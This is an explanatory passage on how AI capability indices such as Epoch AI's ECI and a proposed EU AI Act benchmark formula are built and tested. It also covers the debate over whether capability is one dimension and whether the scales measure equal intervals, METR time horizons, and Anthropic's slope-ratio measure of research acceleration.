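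Under this formula, a gain of ten ECI points multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark (its expected score divided by its expected failure rate) by e^(10α), whatever level the model starts from. This factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI therefore treats ECI as an interval scale, meaning that equal differences in ECI represent equal differences in capability. It writes in its *FAQ* that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI.

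### Fitting everything at once

Epoch AI has only the scores to work from, so it estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that reproduce the scores as closely as possible. The estimates depend on each other because a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks.

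Models can therefore be placed on the same scale without having taken the same tests. Suppose an old model has scores on an easy test and a medium one, and a new model has scores on the medium test and a hard one. The medium test connects the two models, and other models that took two of the tests help to determine how far apart the tests are in difficulty. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

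The scores alone cannot determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would keep the differences between them the same, so the predictions would not change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. The paper therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI chose more convenient numbers by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100 degrees. On its own, a score of 150 therefore means only that a model is level with GPT-5.

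### The current Bayesian version

The original paper used least squares, which finds the single set of values with the smallest total squared error. The current index uses Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and the probability of each. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's true value if the calculation's assumptions are right. The calculation does not use a model's training compute, developer or release date.

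The formula gives each benchmark its own noise level, since some tests give more erratic results than others, and reduces that noise as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, the formula allows for a variation of 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes their positions by definition. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

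Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. An earlier version of the rule required four scores of any size. The change makes sense because a score of 99% shows that a model is well above the difficulty of a test but not how far above, and four such scores would be little more informative than one. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. However, a very strong new model may not get an index value until there are enough tests that are hard for it.

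### How well the index works

One test of the index is whether it predicts something outside its own data. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared it with the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but for only about ten models.

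This is decent evidence that the index contains more information than a typical single test. It is weaker evidence about capability in general, because METR's tasks are also tests, mostly of the kind of work developers train models to do.

The paper also tests whether the index can detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which could matter to a regulator. When progress doubled in speed in simulations, the method detected the change within two to three months under realistic conditions. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. In the real data, it found that frontier progress had sped up 1.95-fold around April 2024, just short of the paper's twofold threshold for an acceleration. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

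Epoch AI refits its whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can slightly change a model's value even if its benchmark scores stay the same. This hardly matters for a chart of progress. But if a law set a threshold at an index value such as 150, a model could cross it because of another company's test results, unless the regulator froze the calculation on a particular date.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Item response theory normally avoids this by using the result for each question, but developers often publish only total scores. Developers may also be selective about which scores they publish, so Epoch AI adds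 results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Its developers say this assumption is false but make it for simplicity. A specialised model can excel in its field and still get a low ECI. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction, uses four dimensions instead of one.

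### A formula for the European capability test

The ECI was designed to track progress and has no legal role. Applying the EU's AI Act, however, requires some way to identify "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the Act leaves technical experts to decide what this definition covers.

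Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre. They consider test results potentially more robust than training compute because compute does not reflect factors such as training data quality. Developers usually run such tests anyway, so the extra cost would be small.

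The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The regulator standardises each column by subtracting its average score and dividing by a measure of the scores' spread. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this sum, the first principal component, is high for models that are good at most of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. It accounts for 69% of the variation in their data, while *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a newer sample.

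Their worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; GPQA-diamond; MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It produces this formula, in which a score of 73.5% goes in as 0.735:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

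The subtraction at the end puts the average model at zero. The analysis weighted the four standardised benchmarks almost equally, at between 23% and 26% each. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together, so a gain of one percentage point is larger relative to the differences between models. Because the weights come from the spread of scores in the sample, nobody has to decide how much science should count compared with programming.

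The analysis produces a ranking but no threshold. The authors suggest that the regulator should choose a model that it considers borderline and use its score. They picked GPT-4o as an illustration, and said that by July 2025 a more capable model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4, would be more realistic. These are some of the results:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Rank of 33 |
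|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.108 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 | 31 |

For GPT-4o, the four products are 1.44, 1.91, 1.09 and 1.79. They add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The published figure of 0.993 is slightly higher because it was calculated with unrounded weights. The threshold is the published figure rounded to 0.99.

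Llama 3.1 405B falls well below that line, although its training compute was almost four times the European threshold. A benchmark test of this kind and the compute presumption can therefore classify the same model differently. If the Commission accepted such scores as evidence, Meta might use them to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

### What the robustness tests leave open

Mistral Large misses the threshold by 0.051. Each percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds about 0.033, so the model would need to score about 1.6 points higher on that test to reach it. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so that means three or four more right answers. In a real system, this gap could determine whether the French company Mistral had to carry out the risk assessments and security work that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk.

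Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable their results were by changing the data and comparing the new ranking of models with the original. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points added to the scores | 0.97 |
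| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 trials | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 trials | 0.81 |

The ranking is very stable. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and only nine of these switched order, giving a tau of 0.97. The paper calls the method robust enough for all practical purposes, although it describes the tests as preliminary.

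But a legal threshold has to classify each model correctly, and a measure averaged over 528 pairs reveals little about whether it does. By a rough calculation, if each of Mistral Large's four test scores varied independently by 2.5 points, the smallest noise level in the study, its combined score would typically vary by about 0.13, more than twice its distance from the threshold. With the weights and threshold held fixed, Mistral Large would cross the threshold in about one trial in three, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is above it, would drop below in about one in five.

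The authors consider even 2.5 points a large disturbance, but with noise of only one point, Mistral Large would cross the threshold in about one trial in six. Every threshold, including one based on compute, has borderline cases, so this is no reason to reject the method outright. A regulator could handle them by repeating the tests or examining every model within a margin of the threshold. Either way, it would need to know the likely error in each model's combined score, which the robustness tests do not provide.

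### The case of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked 31st of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company without the reasoning training, ranked fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. R1's score of 7.1% on GPQA-diamond should have been a warning, because random guessing on its four-option questions would get about 25%.

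R1's low ranking therefore resulted from an error in how the researchers ran the tests. They propose a staged procedure to save money. A developer would first run only MMLU-Pro, and the regulator would assume that a model scoring below 65% did not have high-impact capabilities. Next would come GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%, and only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the error would have ended its assessment at the first stage.

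Other entries in the table also look wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, compared with 56.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some entries are estimates used to fill gaps, which may or may not explain this one. The paper acknowledges such problems, describing the example as a proof of concept with many known failures and saying that a real implementation would have to be far more rigorous. The robustness tests would be unlikely to reveal an error like R1's, because they start from the faulty table and measure how much the ranking changes from there.

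### Keeping the formula up to date

The formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, which a model would get by scoring perfectly on all four tests. OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.107 by early 2025. ECI has no maximum, but it too can only tell the best models apart if the benchmarks are hard enough.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, threshold, models and testing instructions every six months, perhaps with help from an expert group. They would count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. The threshold would normally rise at each update to keep pace with the most advanced models, and some older models would drop out of the class.

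The tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues chose show why updates matter. They suspected that HumanEval was already saturated by May 2025. They also wanted to add two tests of agentic ability, meaning the ability to carry out a task in many steps with software tools. One was a 50-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. They published the proposal in October 2025, and OpenAI's audit appeared about four months later. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer public benchmarks so that developers can test their own models, but public questions are also the most likely to end up in training data, so they suggest that the regulator might keep some hidden tests as well.

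A simpler version of the method would put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and either weight them equally or let the regulator weight them by what it considered important. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%, so their order stays the same. The authors think this version would lose very little accuracy and be easier to explain. It would also make the choice of weights visible, so companies and the public could argue about it.

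The study does not settle whether such a score would be a suitable legal tool for classifying models. According to the study, nobody has fully shown what the first component represents, and the choice of models and tests can affect it. General tests would also not be enough to assess a specific danger, since adding programming problems does not help to measure knowledge of biology.

Outside experts wrote the proposal, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre (2025) said at publication that it expected this study and five related ones to inform policy under the AI Act. As of early October 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has adopted the formula or used its power to add benchmarks to the compute threshold by delegated act.

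## Whether capability is one quantity

A capability index rests on two assumptions. The first is that capability has a single dimension, so that one number can order models from less to more capable. The second is that equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in capability. An index could satisfy the first without the second, ranking models well but misleading readers about how far apart they are. Finishing positions in a marathon have the same limitation, since they put runners in order but the gap between first and second place may be one second or ten minutes.

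### How closely benchmarks agree

A model's rank on a mathematics test helps a good deal in guessing its rank on a programming test, which it would not if capability consisted of many unrelated skills. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. Tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, were only slightly more correlated (0.79) than tests in different categories (0.68).

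Principal component analysis gives a similar result, but its strength depends on the tests. The first component held 69% of the variation in the Joint Research Centre example, which used four tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and short programs. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half for a wider collection that also covered video understanding, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method for inferring hidden abilities from scores, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

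Benchmarks may also agree because AI models have improved at most things over time. Scores from a set of models that runs from old to new will be highly correlated almost whatever the tests measure, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's results, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Nearly any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

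*One Capability or Many?* tries to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. In its sample of 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Newer models are also more capable, so the subtraction removes some real differences in capability along with the effect of timing.

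Model size could have a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, Kearns analysed the scores of open models on 19 reasoning tasks. He found a main factor that explained 72% of the common variation and concluded that it was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. His preferred analysis, which takes size into account and converts the scores with an S-shaped curve, instead produced two factors, explaining 41% and 36%. However, a version that used the curve but ignored size produced almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change. In *One Capability or Many?*, a similar conversion had the opposite effect, raising the main factor's share to 91.8%.

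The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the analysis. Researchers have reported one, two, three or eight factors. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements largely to changes in which models researchers study. The number also depends on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

A more practical test is whether adding dimensions improves forecasts. If it doesn't, a single index is adequate. *One Capability or Many?* hid each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with simple linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. On this evidence, one number summarizes today's general-purpose models well, and what it misses is fairly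 small on average.

### Deep and contingent explanations

The most interesting exception in Epoch AI's data is the second component, which gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates software over many steps and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham, who wrote the analysis, showed the weights to a colleague, who recognised the pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

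This component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so it describes a model's style rather than its overall level. It is only slightly larger than the components that random data would produce. Burnham takes it fairly seriously anyway, because it fits what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities. The company had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

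Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so every large developer works on all the abilities at once.

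Benchmark scores would be roughly the same in both cases. Similarly, if schools whose pupils do well in music also do well in physics, musical training might help with physics, or rich schools might hire good teachers in both subjects.

Burnham suggests building a benchmark for an unusual task that models have not been trained on. If scores on it still followed the first component, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. Burnham also suspects that tests on which leading models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the selection of benchmarks. Researchers could also train an open model further on one skill and measure whether unrelated skills improved.

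Burnham considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though that training could also improve other skills.

A regulator would interpret the same index differently depending on which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, a rise in general capability is a reasonable warning that untested skills, including dangerous ones, may have improved too. If the contingent explanation is right, the correlations reflect a business strategy that could change. A developer could then train a model intensively in a field such as virology and produce a dangerous model with an unremarkable index value. Existing scores can't rule this out, because they come mostly from companies that try to make their models good at everything.

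### Four axes instead of one

The case for a single dimension is much weaker when people are measured alongside models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. If puzzles and science questions have fixed places on one scale of difficulty, giving each person or model a single ability value cannot account for both patterns.

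The four-axis reconstruction of the ECI deals with this by giving every model and group of people four ability values. Its developers named the axes after the tests that best define them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering (mostly older, largely saturated tests). Each benchmark measures its own mix of the four. When some scores were left out of the calculation, the reconstruction predicted them much better than the developers' one-axis version did.

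Whether AI has reached human level depends on which capability is measured. On scientific knowledge, the best models are above every human group in the data, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, they have probably passed the average person but not human experts. On agentic tasks, they were at about the level of a skilled generalist in late summer 2026. A single index would merge these three results into one answer.

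Four numbers fit the evidence better than one, but each is harder to estimate. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four runs in ten placed some human groups differently. The values for legacy question answering are especially unreliable for frontier models, since nobody has run those older tests on them.

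### Ordinal and interval scales

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines each type of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. For an ordinal scale, these are all the changes that preserve the order. If three models have values of 130, 140 and 150, replacing these with 1, 2 and 50 loses no information, because the size of the gaps has no meaning.

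On an interval scale, which Epoch AI takes the ECI to be, the sizes of the gaps do carry meaning. The only harmless changes are moving the zero and changing the size of the unit:

new value = a × old value + b, where a is greater than 0

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, with a = 1.8 and b = 32. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and both become steps of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. An interval scale does not need a true zero, and Celsius does not have one, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

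*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* likewise gives a score like the ECI as an example of an interval scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) is more cautious and calls the choice of scale for a hidden factor arbitrary. Nobody can observe capability directly to check whether a ten-point gap at the bottom of the index represents the same difference in capability as a ten-point gap at the top.

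### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Gregory Lewis makes the fullest case against treating these as interval scales in an August 2026 forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis accepts that a model with better scores is probably more capable, but he objects to claims about how much more capable it is or whether progress is speeding up.

His argument is about the S-shaped curve that converts benchmark scores into ECI values. The curve determines how much capability each gain in score represents, and Epoch AI chose it by convention. Suppose three models score 88%, 95% and 99% on a test. The table compares the gaps between them under the ECI's curve (for a benchmark with a slope of 1) and under a straight line.

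| Step | Gap under the S-shaped curve | Gap under a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 88% to 95% | 0.95 | 7 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 4 |

The two columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. The step from 95% to 99% is the larger of the two steps under the curve and the smaller under the straight line, but both rank the three models in the same order.

The data here barely help to show which is right, though in principle data could. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, in place of the curve. The two fitted the scores almost equally well, explaining 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation.

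Lewis regards this as a minor problem on its own, since most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture of progress. He is more concerned that the method assumes every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all convert into general capability in the same way. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

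This matters because researchers design new tests to separate the models they currently have. If newer tests separate models more sharply for reasons unrelated to progress, the index may overstate how fast models improved. Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024, when the ECI appears to rise faster. Reasoning models arrived around then, along with many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at which those models are especially good. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

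Lewis reasonably calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the slopes would also be steeper if the tests had improved and the index had correctly allowed for it. A reader asked what would count as a test and suggested recalculating the index with other curves, or with only the benchmarks that predate each model. Lewis expected the acceleration to remain largely intact under both changes. He would treat its disappearance as strong evidence against a real acceleration, but its persistence as little evidence for one.

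The other replies mostly accepted the argument. One commenter wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another observed that temperature is not a simple quantity either, since a scale based on an ideal gas and one based on electrical conductivity agree only at the two points where people set them to match. Lewis makes a similar comparison between mercury and alcohol thermometers. Physicists eventually developed a theory that settled which temperature scale to use, and he leaves open whether a theory could do the same for AI.

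### Two scales that disagree about the same models

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Lewis gives 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The table below compares the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 on both measures.

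| Step | Rise in ECI | Rise in time horizon | Doublings of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24.2 points | about 210 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 points | about 505 minutes | 1.7 |

On the ECI, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than four times as large as the next one. Measured in minutes, it was less than half as large, although both measures rank the three models in the same order.

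In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The GPT-5 figure predates the correction, and the Opus 4.6 figure probably includes it. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were a further 20% lower, it would still exceed GPT-5's by about 360 minutes.

Counting the horizon in doublings, as in the last column, removes most of the conflict. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is then the larger on both measures. One commenter on Lewis's post made this point, arguing that the two measures are the same thing in different units. But somebody still has to decide whether equal amounts of capability correspond to equal numbers of minutes or of doublings.

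Lewis favours measuring capability in doublings of the time horizon rather than in minutes. The time people need for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder for them, so a steady gain in ability would produce an exponential rise in the horizon. He notes that each gain of about 6 percentage points in a model's score on METR's tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling. He puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, so the move to Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes. Measuring capability in minutes would lead to the strange conclusion that this one update was a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

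Lewis finds only a loose link between the length of the tasks a model can do and its value to employers. A model that can do eight-hour tasks in METR's set cannot necessarily do a day's work. The argument for measuring capability in minutes is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them.

Better performance on short tasks can also lower a model's fitted time horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every short task it failed, its horizon would be about 25% lower, because the best-fitting curve would fall more steeply and reach 50% sooner. Lewis argues that this happens because METR joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones that separate models more sharply, and one curve cannot fit both well. He thinks this join could explain part of the apparent 2024 acceleration in the time horizon too. If so,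 the time horizon and the ECI may share a distortion, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of the acceleration than it appears.

### What thresholds and claims of acceleration need

To be used with a threshold, an index only has to put models in the right order. If a regulator examines every model with an index value above 150, it could square all the values and raise the threshold to 22,500, and the same models would qualify. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities also concerns order, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Doubts about the index's intervals therefore matter little for this use.

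The ranking of models seems fairly reproducible. *Messier* (2026) calculated a capability scale from a separate collection of test results and compared its ranking of 74 models with the ECI's. The rank correlation was 0.84, and about the same for separate scales of programming and mathematics. This is close agreement overall, but it leaves room for disputes about models near a threshold. A threshold also depends on capability having roughly one dimension. If one model is better at programming and another at biology, their order depends on how much each subject counts.

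Claiming that progress is accelerating means comparing distances between scores, which requires an interval scale. Of the three models in the table above, GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5. The second step was 1.1 times as fast as the first in ECI points per year, 1.4 times as fast in doublings of the time horizon, and almost 12 times as fast in minutes of time horizon. Two steps are too few to establish a trend, but the same three releases could be reported as steady progress or as a sharp acceleration, depending on the scale.

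Anthropic already uses a measure of this kind in its safety assessments. It introduced a "slope ratio" in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks published with the model. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which the card treats as doubling the pace of progress.

To calculate the ratio, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted its own models' scores against time, leaving out any model that did not advance its frontier. It then fitted one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The card reports ratios between 1.86 and 4.3 for three breakpoints, each at one of the models before Mythos Preview. For the lowest ratio, which has its breakpoint at Claude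 Opus 4.5, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

Moving the zero of the scale or changing its units would not affect this ratio, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others would. The choice of breakpoint alone can move the ratio above or below 2. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, and most of those it had were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely on the scale. Its error bars show how the values vary when it recalculates them with random subsets of the benchmarks. They do not account for the possibility that a different curve would change the ratio.

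Anthropic did not treat the ratio as decisive. It accepted that the trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Staff who made the advances said they had done so without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly. The ratio also cannot show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute, because any help from AI in building it would have come from earlier models. Technical staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Several early reports of major discoveries by the model proved overstated on closer inspection.

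Later cards provide less data for the ratio. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted in an online discussion, put that model about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, compared with nearly six points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 did not enter the ratio because it was less capable than Mythos Preview. A model that falls back towards the old trend therefore does not lower the ratio. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise concludes that the model does not advance the frontier. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again found no dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

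## Whether these numbers put different concerns on one scale

A capability index ranks models fairly reliably as long as their abilities rise and fall together. But legislators care about capability because of how it may affect people's health, security, rights and jobs. A common objection to single numbers is that they make these concerns look like different amounts of one thing.

### Commensuration, counting, classifying and ranking

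Sociologists use the word "commensuration" for turning different qualities into amounts of one common quantity. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who wrote the standard article on it in 1998, define it as comparing different entities according to a common metric. Prices and cost-benefit analysis both do this.

One example is a liberal arts college that gave its professors generous raises. Some professors offered to share the money with the college's worse-paid staff, but administrators refused because magazines rank colleges on professors' pay, among other things, and evidently not on staff pay. In a ranking like that, a college can make up for larger classes by paying professors more, since both affect the same score.

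Ranking a library's books by overall merit commensurates them, or puts their different qualities on one scale, because someone has to decide how much good prose can make up for factual errors. Differences between the books then become differences "in degrees, not kind", which is how *What Numbers Do* describes the effect of numbers in general. Counting the books doesn't commensurate them, because each book counts as one whatever is in it. Neither does classifying them as fiction or reference, since that puts neither kind above the other. Ranking them by number of pages uses only one quality, so it doesn't require anyone to weigh one quality against another.

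Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, so calculating it does not combine different human concerns. Only the way a law uses the total could put those concerns on one scale. A capability index puts different skills on one scale when it is calculated.

### The objection as an argument

The objection to a rule based on a single number has three steps:

1. The rule orders models by one number.
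2. That number stands for several distinct concerns.
3. The rule therefore treats those concerns as amounts of one thing.

Using one number to address several concerns does not necessarily put them on one scale. In many countries people can vote, sign contracts and buy alcohol at 18. Legislators use age as a proxy for political judgement, financial sense and the ability to handle drink because all three tend to increase with it, without treating them as amounts of one quality.

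A useful test for commensuration (putting different things on one scale) is whether more of one thing can make up for less of another. For example, the law would be treating financial sense and political understanding as one quality if a 17-year-old could make up for poor financial sense with a good grasp of politics. For AI, the answer depends on whether the number combines capabilities, risks or values.

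### Exchange rates between capabilities

Capability indices let a gain on one benchmark offset a loss on another. The formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for the EU's capability test multiplies each benchmark score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can calculate the exchange rate between two benchmarks. GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has a weight of 3.27, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, has a weight of 1.98. A model that loses 10 percentage points on GPQA-diamond loses 0.327 from its combined score. A gain of about 16.5 points on HumanEval would offset that loss (0.165 × 1.98 ≈ 0.327).

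| Benchmark | Weight | Gain that makes up for 10 points lost on GPQA-diamond |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 2.60 | 12.6 points |
| MATH-level-5 (mathematics) | 2.30 | 14.2 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.98 | 16.5 points |

This is compensatory aggregation, in which a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another. In the study's own example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 8.5 points lower than Claude 3 Opus on the science questions but finished slightly higher overall, at 0.523 against 0.493. It did so because it scored 7.5 points higher in mathematics, 3.8 higher on MMLU-Pro and 1.8 higher in programming. A regulator worried about chemical weapons might well care more about the science score than about the other three together.

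These exchange rates came out of the statistical method, and nobody chose them. Principal component analysis gave GPQA-diamond only about 1.08 times the weight of HumanEval, based on how closely each test's scores moved with the others. The method then divided each test's weight by the spread of its scores, which was about 1.53 times as wide on HumanEval. Multiplying 1.08 by 1.53 gives 1.65, the number of HumanEval points that equal one point on GPQA-diamond.

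A correlation shows how closely a test agrees with the other tests. Neither part of the calculation accounts for how important a test's subject is. If models' scores on a test of pathogen knowledge had little relation to their other scores, the test would get a low weight, even if the regulator was very worried about pathogens.

The spread depends on which models are in the sample. Four of the 33 models scored below 23% on HumanEval, and they account for about three quarters of the variance on that test, calculated from the published scores. One of them is DeepSeek-R1, whose low scores came from a testing error. Without those four models, and with the correlation-based weights unchanged, a gain of only about 7 points on HumanEval would make up for 10 points lost on GPQA-diamond. A point in programming would then count for more than a point in science, even though nobody had reconsidered how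 important either subject is.

Once a regulator adopted the formula, these weights would have the same effect as a deliberate judgement that one point in science is worth 1.65 points in programming. But a company disputing its classification would find no official who had made that judgement and could defend it. If the regulator set the weights itself, as the study also suggests, it would at least have to give reasons.

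The exchange rates make little difference to most models, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. This is why removing models from the sample hardly changed the study's ranking. The rates matter most for models with uneven abilities, including specialised ones that might be dangerous in a single field.

Minimum scores limit how far a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another, but the minimums in the study's staged procedure work only in the developer's favour. GPT-4o mini scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, below the illustrative minimum of 65%, so it would be excused before anyone considered its 87.8% on HumanEval.

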